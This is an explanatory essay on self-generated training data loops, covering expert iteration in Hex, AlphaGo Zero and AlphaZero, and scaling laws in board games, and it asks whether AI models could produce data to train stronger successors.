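# Self-play and expert iteration as evidence on whether AI models can generate their successors' training data

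## What a self-generated data loop is

A self-generated data loop is a cycle in which a machine-learning model produces data, some procedure selects or improves the data, and the same model or a later one trains on the result. Programs for Go and chess reached superhuman strength this way, by learning from games they played against themselves. Researchers have since built similar loops for language models, which train on their own solutions to math and programming problems. All of these systems provide evidence on whether a model can produce data good enough to train a better model.

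The question matters partly because human writing is finite. Language models learn mostly from text that people have put on the internet, measured in tokens (a token is about 0.8 of an English word). In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that language models would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pre-training roughly quadruples each year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

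Forecasts of AI progress also depend on the answer because some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. An AI doing that research would soon need data that no human has written. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson posits a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can readily draw from human experts and the things they have built. Above that ceiling, an AI has no human examples to copy and must construct better data than any that exists. It would also lack material on new techniques. Today's models learned the current methods of AI research from millions of blog posts, tutorials and codebases, but none of these exist for a technique that an AI has just invented.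 Davidson thinks AI could write the missing material, and that doing so would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, expects a longer delay. In Transformer's news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI research relies on many skills for which the data does not exist yet.

### The terms and the four steps

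Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, formally a probability distribution π(a|s) over the actions a available in a situation s. In Go, the situation is the board and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. The verifier is whatever is used to judge which outputs are good. It can be the rules of a game, an answer key, a proof checker, a set of program tests or another model.

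Amplification improves on a model's first answer by using more computation, such as by looking many moves ahead or by sampling a hundred answers and keeping the best. Distillation trains a model to reproduce the outputs of an amplified or stronger system, so that it can answer directly without the long computation. Expert iteration alternates the two in a loop.

A self-generated data loop needs a training signal. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go. For most real-world tasks, a human has to demonstrate the work or judge it, and some tasks, such as designing a complicated transit system, are too large for a human to do either. Expert iteration, they wrote, reinforces an existing training signal, so it does not supply one for tasks that have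 none.

A self-generated data loop has four steps, and new information can enter at each.

1. Obtain problems. These may be board positions, mathematics questions or programs to write. People can supply them, which brings in outside information, or the model can write its own. In language-model self-play one copy of the model, the proposer, often writes problems and another, the solver, attempts them. Difficulty matters here: *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that a model learns little from data that are too simple or too hard for it at its current level.
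2. Generate. The model attempts the problems. If it only writes text, nothing enters from outside. If it runs code or acts in a simulator, the responses can tell it things it did not know.
3. Select or improve. A verifier throws out bad attempts, or a search replaces them with better ones. Each verdict from an independent verifier carries information that the model may have lacked.
4. Train. The model, or a new one, learns from what is left. Developers can add outside information by mixing in human data.

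For language models, the loop usually starts from a base model, which has already been trained on large amounts of mostly human text and so contains a great deal of human knowledge before step 1. The "self" in self-improvement is also used loosely. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require only that the loop run repeatedly and without continuous human supervision, and they allow teacher models and outside verifiers.

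### Where new information comes from

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that a loop with no outside input can improve a model at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, consider an ability X that training aims at, a model P at the start of a round and the updated model P′ at the end of it. Suppose that the model generates its data and trains on them with no other signal about X. Then

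I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells about another. The result follows from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality: processing a thing cannot make it more informative about something else. External data or verification against the truth breaks the assumption, and the limit goes with it. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a similar list of ways out (fresh human data, feedback from an environment, a fixed verifier) and adds that the verifier has to be independent of the model's current state.

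*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compared two loops that tried to recover a hidden rule over repeated cycles of training. The first trained only on its own evidence, and its accuracy on outside tests stayed nearly flat. The second had an independent verifier and reached an accuracy of 0.99, 0.45 higher than the first loop. Both loops perfectly fitted the evidence they had accepted, so a model's agreement with itself was no sign of improvement.

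Read too broadly, the theorem would rule out things that have already happened. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm fit into a short program, so by the classical measures, running it creates almost no information. Yet the trained network contains megabytes of learned structure about openings, tactics and strategy. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the classical measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power and so already knows every consequence of the rules. For a learner with limited computing power, working out those consequences produces something to learn.

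How much a model can learn from computed data depends on the computation. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of running three cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a simple fixed rule. All three took the same amount of computation to run. The models mastered the first almost at once, made no progress on the second, whose output looked random to them, and kept improving on the third throughout training. So a loop can gain from computation too long for the model to do in one step, as well as from a check that does not depend on the model, and game-playing programs have both.

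### Expert Iteration in the game of Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the Expert Iteration algorithm and tried it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, 9×9 in these experiments. Black wins by connecting the north and south edges, and White wins by connecting the east and west edges.

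The expert is a Monte Carlo tree search, a slow process that simulates thousands of games from the current position, tracks how each move fares, and spends more simulations on the moves that do well. The apprentice is a neural network that quickly predicts a probability for every move from the board position, without looking ahead. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the search analyses each one, and a new network learns to predict the search's results. The new network then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger too.

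The guidance works through the score by which the search picks its next move to explore. Leaving aside a refinement that speeds up early estimates, a move a gets

r/n + c√(log N / n) + w·π(a|s)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of times the search has tried the move, r the total reward from those tries, N the number of visits to the position, and c and w are constants. The first term is the move's average result. The second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The third favours moves that the apprentice likes, and it shrinks as n grows, so the search can overrule the apprentice once it has evidence of its own.

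The choice of training target affected how well the network played. Anthony and colleagues trained it to match the share of the search's effort spent on each move, n/N, by minimising −Σ (n/N) log π(a|s), rather than to name only the move the search preferred. Networks trained on the two targets failed to predict the search's top choice about equally often (47.0% for the single-move target, 47.7% for the distribution), but the one trained on the distribution was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. Differences in Elo rating predict how often one player beats another, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, the distribution target penalises confusing them only lightly, so the network can focus on being accurate in positions where a mistake matters more.

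After training on three more batches of 100,000 moves, the network gained another 120 Elo and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so distillation had lost almost nothing. Amplification then added a lot, as a search guided by the network beat the plain search in 97% of games, even though consulting the network halved its speed. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

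The team compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no search and makes the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. Both methods started from the same network. Averaged over five runs, Expert Iteration improved steadily and learned stronger policies with fewer network evaluations. The team's explanation is that a tree search considers several replies to each move, so its plans do not overfit to one opponent. In a longer run, they added an estimate of who was winning and generated about 7.4 million more expert moves. By the end, the apprentices, playing without any search, comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training, which I think is the clearest sign in the Hex results that the loop was compounding.

 

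Anthony and colleagues then matched the finished program against MoHex 1.0, an older version of a hand-engineered program. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. Expert Iteration used 10,000 simulations for every move, which took about 0.3 seconds per move.

| MoHex 1.0 setting | MoHex time per move | Expert Iteration win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations | about 0.2 s | 75.3% |
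| 100,000 simulations | about 2 s | 59.3% |
| 4 seconds, with endgame solver | 4 s | 55.6% |

Expert Iteration was competitive with the best Hex programs of its time but may not have surpassed them. Its 75.3% win rate against MoHex 1.0 corresponds to a lead of only about 195 Elo. MoHex 2.0, which the team could not obtain, is about 250 Elo stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11×11 board, though its lead is usually slightly smaller on smaller boards. However, Expert Iteration's training curves had not flattened when the run ended. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, applied the same idea to Go with roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

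### Self-play and successors

Expert iteration and self-play are separate techniques, though the Hex loop used both. Self-play means generating data by having a model act against, or set tasks for, copies of itself. In Hex, it supplied the positions, and the tree search supplied the moves for the network to learn from. The positions could have come from a library of human games without changing the rest of the algorithm. Paul Christiano has made the same point, noting that the early examples happened to be board games but that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, used the same scheme on single-player games, where there is no opponent to copy. Self-play can also run without any amplification, if a network plays itself and reinforces the moves that won.

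The second distinction, between a model improving itself and a model training its successor, matters more for forecasts. A model that improves itself builds on its existing weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A successor is a separate, later model, and if developers train it from scratch, anything it learns from the older model has to come through the data. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) treats the long time this retraining takes as something that could slow a software intelligence explosion. Companies already routinely train models on data from other models, but the data often go from their largest models to smaller, cheaper ones. This saves money but doesn't show that a model can generate the data to train a better one.

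*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's output can help to train a better model. A language model rewrote web documents in forms such as tutorials and tables, and separate models trained on mixtures of the originals and rewrites. One of these models, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation, predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 test sources, though the rewriter was slightly better on average. In a stricter test, the rewriter and its successors all drew on the same 5 billion tokens of web text. The successors consistently outperformed their rewriter, and at every size up to 3 billion parameters they beat the best model trained on the original text alone. So a model can write data that helps to train a better one. But the successors in the stricter test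 also had more training computation than their rewriter, and every rewrite started from an existing web document. The experiment also did not repeat the cycle to see whether the gains would build up.

### Questions to ask of each loop

Loops can be compared by asking, among other things, who supplied the problems, what verified the outputs and what amplified the model's performance. In Hex, the apprentice supplied the problems by playing itself. The rules of the game verified the outputs, since they settle every finished game without error and with very little computation. The amplifier was a tree search of a kind that people had designed years earlier.

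A loop reaches a plateau when further rounds bring little or no measured gain. The Hex run ended before reaching one. For language models, where the plateau falls can depend on the measure. Training may make a model more likely to get a problem right at the first attempt without raising its pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In that case the model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but has not learned to solve new ones.

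In Hex, the data trained a separate model only in a narrow sense. Anthony and colleagues reset the network's weights before each round of training, so each apprentice trained on the data from scratch, but it had the same design as the previous one and played the same game.

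## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go from self-play alone

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that DeepMind trained without any human games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes the program's design and results. Like the Hex program of Anthony and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero learned through expert iteration, and it became stronger than any human player.

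Before AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind had built three strong versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Both first learned to imitate human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and received extra, hand-picked information about the board. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so it played randomly at first.

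### One network and a tree search

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is the current board, the seven positions before it and the colour to play. The network outputs a list **p** of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates how likely the player to move is to win.

The amplifier is a Monte Carlo tree search. Earlier Go programs evaluated a position partly by playing fast, rough games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero's search uses v instead. During self-play, it runs 1,600 simulations per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps.

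1. Select. The search starts at the current position and follows moves it has already explored. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

   U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P(s,a) is the network's probability for it, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of tries across all moves b from that position, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores.
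2. Expand and evaluate. When the search reaches a position new to the tree, it runs the network once to get move probabilities and a value v.
3. Back up. The search adds v to the record of every move on the path and recalculates the averages Q.

As in the Hex program, the network's influence on a move fades as the search tries that move more often. Suppose c_puct is 1 and the search has made 100 tries from a position. If the network gave one move a probability of 0.5 and the search has tried it 80 times, its U is about 0.06. If the network gave another move a probability of 0.05 and the search has tried it 4 times, its U is 0.10. Of these two, the search will try the less probable move next unless its average result is worse by about 0.04 or more.

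When the simulations end, the search converts its visit counts N(s,a) into new move probabilities **π**, with π(a) proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ controls how varied the moves are. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1.

### What the network learns from each game

For every position in a self-play game, the program stores the position s, the search probabilities **π** and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

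l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the network for predicting the winner wrongly. The second penalises it for giving different move probabilities from the search, which is the distillation step. The third keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. Once trained, the network guides a new search. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) treats this cycle as a special case of generalized policy improvement, a standard scheme in reinforcement learning.

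The search supplies a target for every move, including the moves of the player who lost. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, contrasts this with making all the moves from won games more likely. A game of Go can last 300 moves, and the result alone reveals little about which ones were good. Jang also explains that the gains can compound, because once a network learns to reproduce the outcome of 1,000 simulations, the next 1,000 start from that level of play.

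However, the search is not guaranteed to choose better moves than the network. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) states formally that an improvement step yields a policy at least as good in every situation when the values of all actions are exact, but may not when they are approximate. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) likewise says that the search improves play as long as its value estimates are accurate enough.

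Jang gives an example of how this can fail. Programs usually resign lost games to save time. If they resign too often, the training data no longer include late positions, the network gets worse at judging them, and the errors spread back up the search tree to the current move. To prevent wrongful resignations, DeepMind made the program play 10% of its self-play games to the end and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won. David Silver, the paper's first author, said in an online Q&A in October 2017 that an earlier version of AlphaGo, the one preparing to play Lee Sedol, occasionally suffered from "delusions", in which it misjudged the board for many moves in a row.

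A random network can start learning accurate values because the rules determine the winner of every finished game, however badly both sides played. Positions near the end are easy to judge, so the network can learn those first, and the search then carries that knowledge back to earlier positions. According to Jang, 50,000 games of random play on a small 9×9 board are enough to learn a fairly good value estimate. The rules serve as the verifier in the four-step loop, and because they do not depend on the network, they supply the outside information.

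### Producing the games

Three processes ran in parallel. In the first, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself per iteration. In the second, the training process drew batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and saved a new version of the network every 1,000 training steps. In the third, each saved version played 400 games against the current best and took over generating data only if it won more than 55% of them.

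A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. The threshold was meant to filter out luck, and it did so fairly well, since a network exactly as strong as the current best would pass only about one time in 50.

The games also needed variety. The program set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each game, so that it sometimes played moves other than the top-ranked one. At the start of each search, it also mixed the network's move probabilities with random noise, weighted at 25%, so that the search could try any legal move but still reject bad ones.

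Self-play often fails because each version learns only to beat the one before. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper beats one who always throws rock but loses to one who always throws scissors, so each new player can beat the last without being any better overall. Silver said that DeepMind's first attempts at learning from self-play alone were unstable, and he credited the search with fixing this.

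Thomas Anthony, the lead author of the Hex paper, joined the same discussion and ruled out several other explanations for the stability. His Hex program was stable even when he rebuilt its data from scratch every round, so he did not attribute the stability to the pool of 500,000 games changing by only 5% per iteration. The program was also stable without the added noise. Anthony credited the search, as his paper had. He added that without a search, a network first learns to steer towards positions that the current player handles badly, and only later learns how the opponent should have replied. A search that looks ahead to such a position can find the better replies first.

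### The two training runs

The first run used a network of 20 residual blocks (groups of layers) and lasted about three days. The program played 4.9 million games and trained on 700,000 batches. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two programs against each other with the same two-hour time limits as in the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0.

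The second run also started from random weights but used a network with 40 blocks. It lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated the resulting program in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Player | Trained on human games? | Hardware for playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
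| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | not stated | 3,055 |

In a separate match with two-hour time limits, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This is close to the roughly 87 wins in 100 that their ratings predict.

Progress was smooth in the three-day run, without the sudden forgetting that earlier work had led people to expect. In the 40-day run, the program improved quickly at first and then much more slowly, but it didn't plateau. It took about 21 days to get from random play to the level of AlphaGo Master, and finished 327 points above it 19 days later, a gain of roughly 17 points a day. Asked why DeepMind had stopped at 40 days, Silver said it was "a question of people and resources and priorities". The three-day run certainly didn't reach the method's limit, since AlphaZero, the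 subject of the next section, beat that version of AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

### What the training cost

AlphaGo Zero needed far more computing power to train than to play. The finished program used four TPUs (Google's chips for running neural networks) to play a match, and people often cite that number as evidence that AlphaGo Zero needed little computing power. During training, updating the network's weights took 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers, and generating the games took many more machines, whose number Silver and colleagues do not give.

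*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates how many TPUs the three-day run needed for self-play. At about 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games take around 414 million seconds, or 13 years, of searching. Finishing in three days would take about 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, or 6,380 TPUs, which would have cost about $3 million to rent at March 2018 prices. The calculation assumes that each machine plays one game at a time, so DeepMind may have needed fewer. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the computing power went into generating the data rather than training on it.

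OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) puts AlphaGo Zero's training computation at about 300,000 times that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network that trained for less than a week on two graphics cards. The cost has since fallen sharply. According to Jang, training a strong Go program now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing power.

### How much the search adds

Search amplified the 40-block network's strength by 2,130 rating points. Without search, always choosing the move with the highest probability, the network scored 3,055 in the tournament, compared with 5,185 with search.

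Under the usual Elo formula, a player who leads by D points has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For D = 2,130 this gives 0.999995, so the network alone would win about one game in 211,000. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10, but that would make a 200-point lead worth only 62%, while they put it at 75%, close to what base 10 gives.)

The 2,130-point gap is only a rough estimate. The two ratings are linked through other opponents rather than through hundreds of thousands of direct games, and small errors in the rating model matter a lot at such a distance. The gap may also be inflated because, as Silver pointed out, self-play makes AlphaGo especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. The tournament search also had five seconds per move, more than twelve times as long as the searches that produced the training data. Search therefore probably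 added fewer than 2,130 points in each round of the training loop.

Even so, the network without search was only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs and had beaten the European champion two years earlier. A gap of that size means the network would win about 37% of games between them. So distillation had produced a network that could choose moves without looking ahead nearly as well as the full AlphaGo Fan program.

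The loop could have kept going only while the search found better moves than the network, since otherwise there would be nothing left to distil. Anthony asked DeepMind whether the search's advantage ever shrinks during training, and Silver's reply did not address the question. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper on MuZero, a closely related program, later tested a single Go network with searches of different lengths over the course of its training. Searching longer remained beneficial throughout. This suggests that the loop does not run out of better moves to copy, at least over runs of that length. The network might still stop learning from them, since a network of fixed size may be unable to absorb everything that a search finds.

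### New networks trained on old games

AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in both network design and training data. To see how much the design mattered, Silver and colleagues trained four new networks on a fixed set of games, the last 2 million from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. None of the four generated its own data, so all were successors of the model that had played the games.

The four networks covered every combination of two design choices:

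- The first choice was between 12 plain convolutional layers, as in AlphaGo Lee, and 20 residual blocks, as in AlphaGo Zero. A convolutional layer looks for local patterns across the board. A residual block contains two such layers and adds its input back to its output, which makes it easier to train a network with many layers.
- The second choice was between two separate networks, one for moves and one for position values, as in AlphaGo Lee, and a single network that does both.

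Each network then played with AlphaGo Zero's search, at five seconds per move. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added around another 600. A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games, and a 1,200-point lead about 99.9%.

All four networks learned from the same games, so new data cannot explain these differences. The gains came from design choices made by people, including the residual design, which DeepMind took from work on image recognition. Self-generated data therefore does not account for all of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee.

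The reasons for each gain are less clear. The residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers in the main part against 12, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the residual connections. Combining the separate networks for predicting moves and winners made predictions of moves slightly less accurate but predictions of the winner more accurate. Part of the benefit was speed, but Silver and colleagues think the larger part came from training one network on both tasks, which pushed it towards a representation of the board useful for both.

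The result is partly encouraging for the question of successors, because a new network could learn from stored games without starting again from random play, and a better design learned much more from the same data. But Silver and colleagues compared the four new players with one another rather than with the program that had produced the games, so the experiment does not show whether a successor trained only on those games would surpass its source. No successor went on to generate data for another.

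### What people supplied

In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is fair as a description of the games it learned from. The program did have some knowledge of Go built in, though, and the paper lists what someone would have to replace to apply the method to another game:

- Perfect knowledge of the rules, including which moves are legal, what position follows each move, when a game ends and who has won.
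- A scoring system called Tromp-Taylor, which the program used in training and in its search.
- The shape of the board. The network receives each position as a 19×19 image, which suits a design that looks for local patterns.
- The symmetries of the game. A Go position keeps its meaning when someone rotates or reflects the board, so the program used rotated and reflected copies of each position as extra training data. It also represented every position from the point of view of the player to move.

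The rules of Go served as both the verifier and a perfect simulator, so the search could explore thousands of possible continuations with the exact result of every move.

Even Go needed a suitable scoring system before a computer could act as the verifier. Human players usually stop once they agree on who controls which parts of the board, and they use judgement to decide which stones are dead and remove them. Tromp-Taylor scoring gives a definite result for any position without the players' agreement, but it can count dead stones as alive unless the game continues until someone captures them. DeepMind used Tromp-Taylor scoring for training and ordinary Chinese rules for matches.

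The list leaves out more general help. People chose the learning algorithm and the network design. An automatic procedure tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, and DeepMind retuned them for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. The 40-day run therefore drew on the three-day run, although its weights and games were new.

### Comparison with a network trained on human games

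Silver and colleagues also trained a 20-block network of the same design to predict human moves, using amateur games from the online Go server KGS. They then tested it and the self-play networks on professional games that none of the networks had trained on.

| Network | Matches the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
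| Self-play, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, and at first it also played better, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. Accuracy at predicting human moves was therefore a poor guide to playing strength. The self-play networks still came to agree with professionals on about half of all moves, without having seen any human games.

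According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better at predicting the winner, but the paper's table, reproduced here, shows the reverse. If the table is right, the self-play network learned more about who was ahead, even in games between humans. The two networks were not trained for this task in quite the same way, though, because Silver and colleagues gave the winner-prediction term only a hundredth of its usual weight when they trained on human games, to avoid overfitting.

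The self-play program learned parts of Go in a different order from people. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as a human beginner does, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of which groups of stones can survive. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board and are among the first things a human player learns. According to Silver, it would sometimes play out a ladder from one side of the board to the other even when the rest of its play was sophisticated.

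The match against AlphaGo Master is a second comparison between learning with and without human games. Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and it lost 89–11 despite its head start from human data. But Master also used the hand-chosen board features and rough playouts of AlphaGo Lee, and Silver and colleagues do not say how long it trained. The result shows that AlphaGo Zero did not need human games to become the stronger player, but it does not establish whether starting from human games limits a program's strength in the long run.

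## AlphaZero and its open-source successors: where game self-play levelled off

Later in 2017, DeepMind turned AlphaGo Zero into a more general program, AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The basic loop stayed the same. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* describes four main changes:

- AlphaZero drops the match that a new AlphaGo Zero network had to win before it could generate games. Training updates a single network continually, and the latest version always plays the games.
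- AlphaZero trains without rotated and reflected boards, because chess and shogi lack Go's symmetries (a pawn, for example, only moves forward).
- AlphaZero's network estimates the expected result rather than the chance of winning, since games of chess and shogi can end in draws.
- DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, apart from the random noise in the search, which it scaled to the usual number of legal moves.

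DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each one from random weights, so nothing learned from chess carried over to shogi. In each run, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the games while 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network.

| Game | Program overtaken in training | Time to overtake it | Final match opponent | Wins–draws–losses | Self-play games |
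|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60–0–40 | 21 million |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs whose methods people had refined by hand for years. The times are short because the training ran on 5,000 TPUs. The full Go run took 34 hours, equivalent to about 19 years on a single TPU.

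AlphaZero's Go result was modest. Its 60–40 score against AlphaGo Zero is a lead of about 70 Elo points, and its opponent was the version trained for three days, not the much stronger one trained for 40. DeepMind did not try to reproduce the 40-day run.

### Why a training curve flattens

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, yet its score in the final match corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. The two tests used different thinking times, but progress seems to have slowed. One possible reason is that chess is nearly solved, leaving little room for better play. Draws may also hide real improvement. The network may be too small to absorb what the search finds, or the run may have ended before the next gain, which would have needed far more computation.

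Draws explain at least part of the result in chess. AlphaZero never lost to Stockfish, but 72 draws held its score to 64%. In shogi it lost eight games and drew only two, for a score of 91%, or a lead of about 400 rating points. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as many players believe, then a program can still make mistakes and be rated close to a perfect player. A program that drew 90% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest would be rated only 35 points lower.

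A chess program shows a similar pattern when it searches longer. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style network from random play in 2.5 days on eight GPUs, then rated it in 100-game matches against versions of Stockfish 13 with fixed search limits.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above | Draws in the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | 24% |
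| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 56% |

Each tenfold increase in search raised the rating by less than the one before, while draws became more common. The gains may have shrunk because of the draws, but longer searches may also have found fewer improvements, and the two effects can't be separated using the ratings alone.

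### Levelling off at perfect play

Hex is a cleaner test, because the program MoHex can play perfectly on small boards. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and measured how far each was from perfect play. The best agents matched MoHex at every size and levelled off because they had almost nothing left to learn. On the 9×9 board, Jones's fastest agent came within 50 Elo points of perfect play after about three hours on one graphics card, whereas the Hex program of Anthony and colleagues was still improving when its run ended.

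The computation needed for perfect play rose roughly exponentially with board size, multiplying by about seven with each step up, such as from 8×8 to 9×9. If that rate held beyond 9×9, the largest board Jones tested, 11×11 would take about 49 times as much computation as 9×9, and 19×19 about 280 million times as much. The 19×19 figure is a very long extrapolation, though within the tested range, curves fitted to small boards predicted results on larger ones well.

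Go on a 9×9 board may also be close to this point, at least in its main openings. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most opening lines that an earlier edition rated as draws kept that rating after much more analysis, although the ratings of some side lines changed considerably.

Jones also found that training and search can substitute for each other. With ten times as much training, an agent needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play at the same strength, because training distills the results of search into the network.

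### Power laws in network size and computation

Between random play and perfect play, Jones's best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, showed that such a straight line on the Elo scale is a power law in playing strength. Let γ be a player's strength, defined so that player i's expected score against player j is

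E = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

The Elo rating is then 400 log₁₀ γ, up to a constant. If strength grows as a power of some resource X, so that γ ∝ X^α, then multiplying X by ten adds 400α points.

Neumann and Gros measured the exponents for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after placing each piece and try to line up five.

| What grows with what | Connect Four | Pentago | Effect of a tenfold increase |
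|---|---|---|---|
| Strength with network size | 0.88 | 0.87 | About 350 Elo, or an 88% score against the smaller network |
| Strength with training computation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 220 Elo, or a 78% score against the agent with less computation |
| Best network size with training computation | 0.62 | 0.63 | A network about 4.2 times as large |

The first exponent applies when agents train long enough that computation no longer limits their strength. The second applies when each network is the best size for its compute budget. The third follows from the other two. If strength grows as N^0.88 in network size N and as C^0.55 in computation C, then the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62.

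A toy game that Paul Christiano suggested to Jones gives some idea of what these exponents mean. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computation wins two times in three, so strength is proportional to computation and the exponent is 1. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same benchmark for independent sampling, which gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation. The Hex agents had a higher exponent, about 1.3, while the Connect Four and Pentago agents had much lower ones. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, though they suggest it may come from the games or the network designs.

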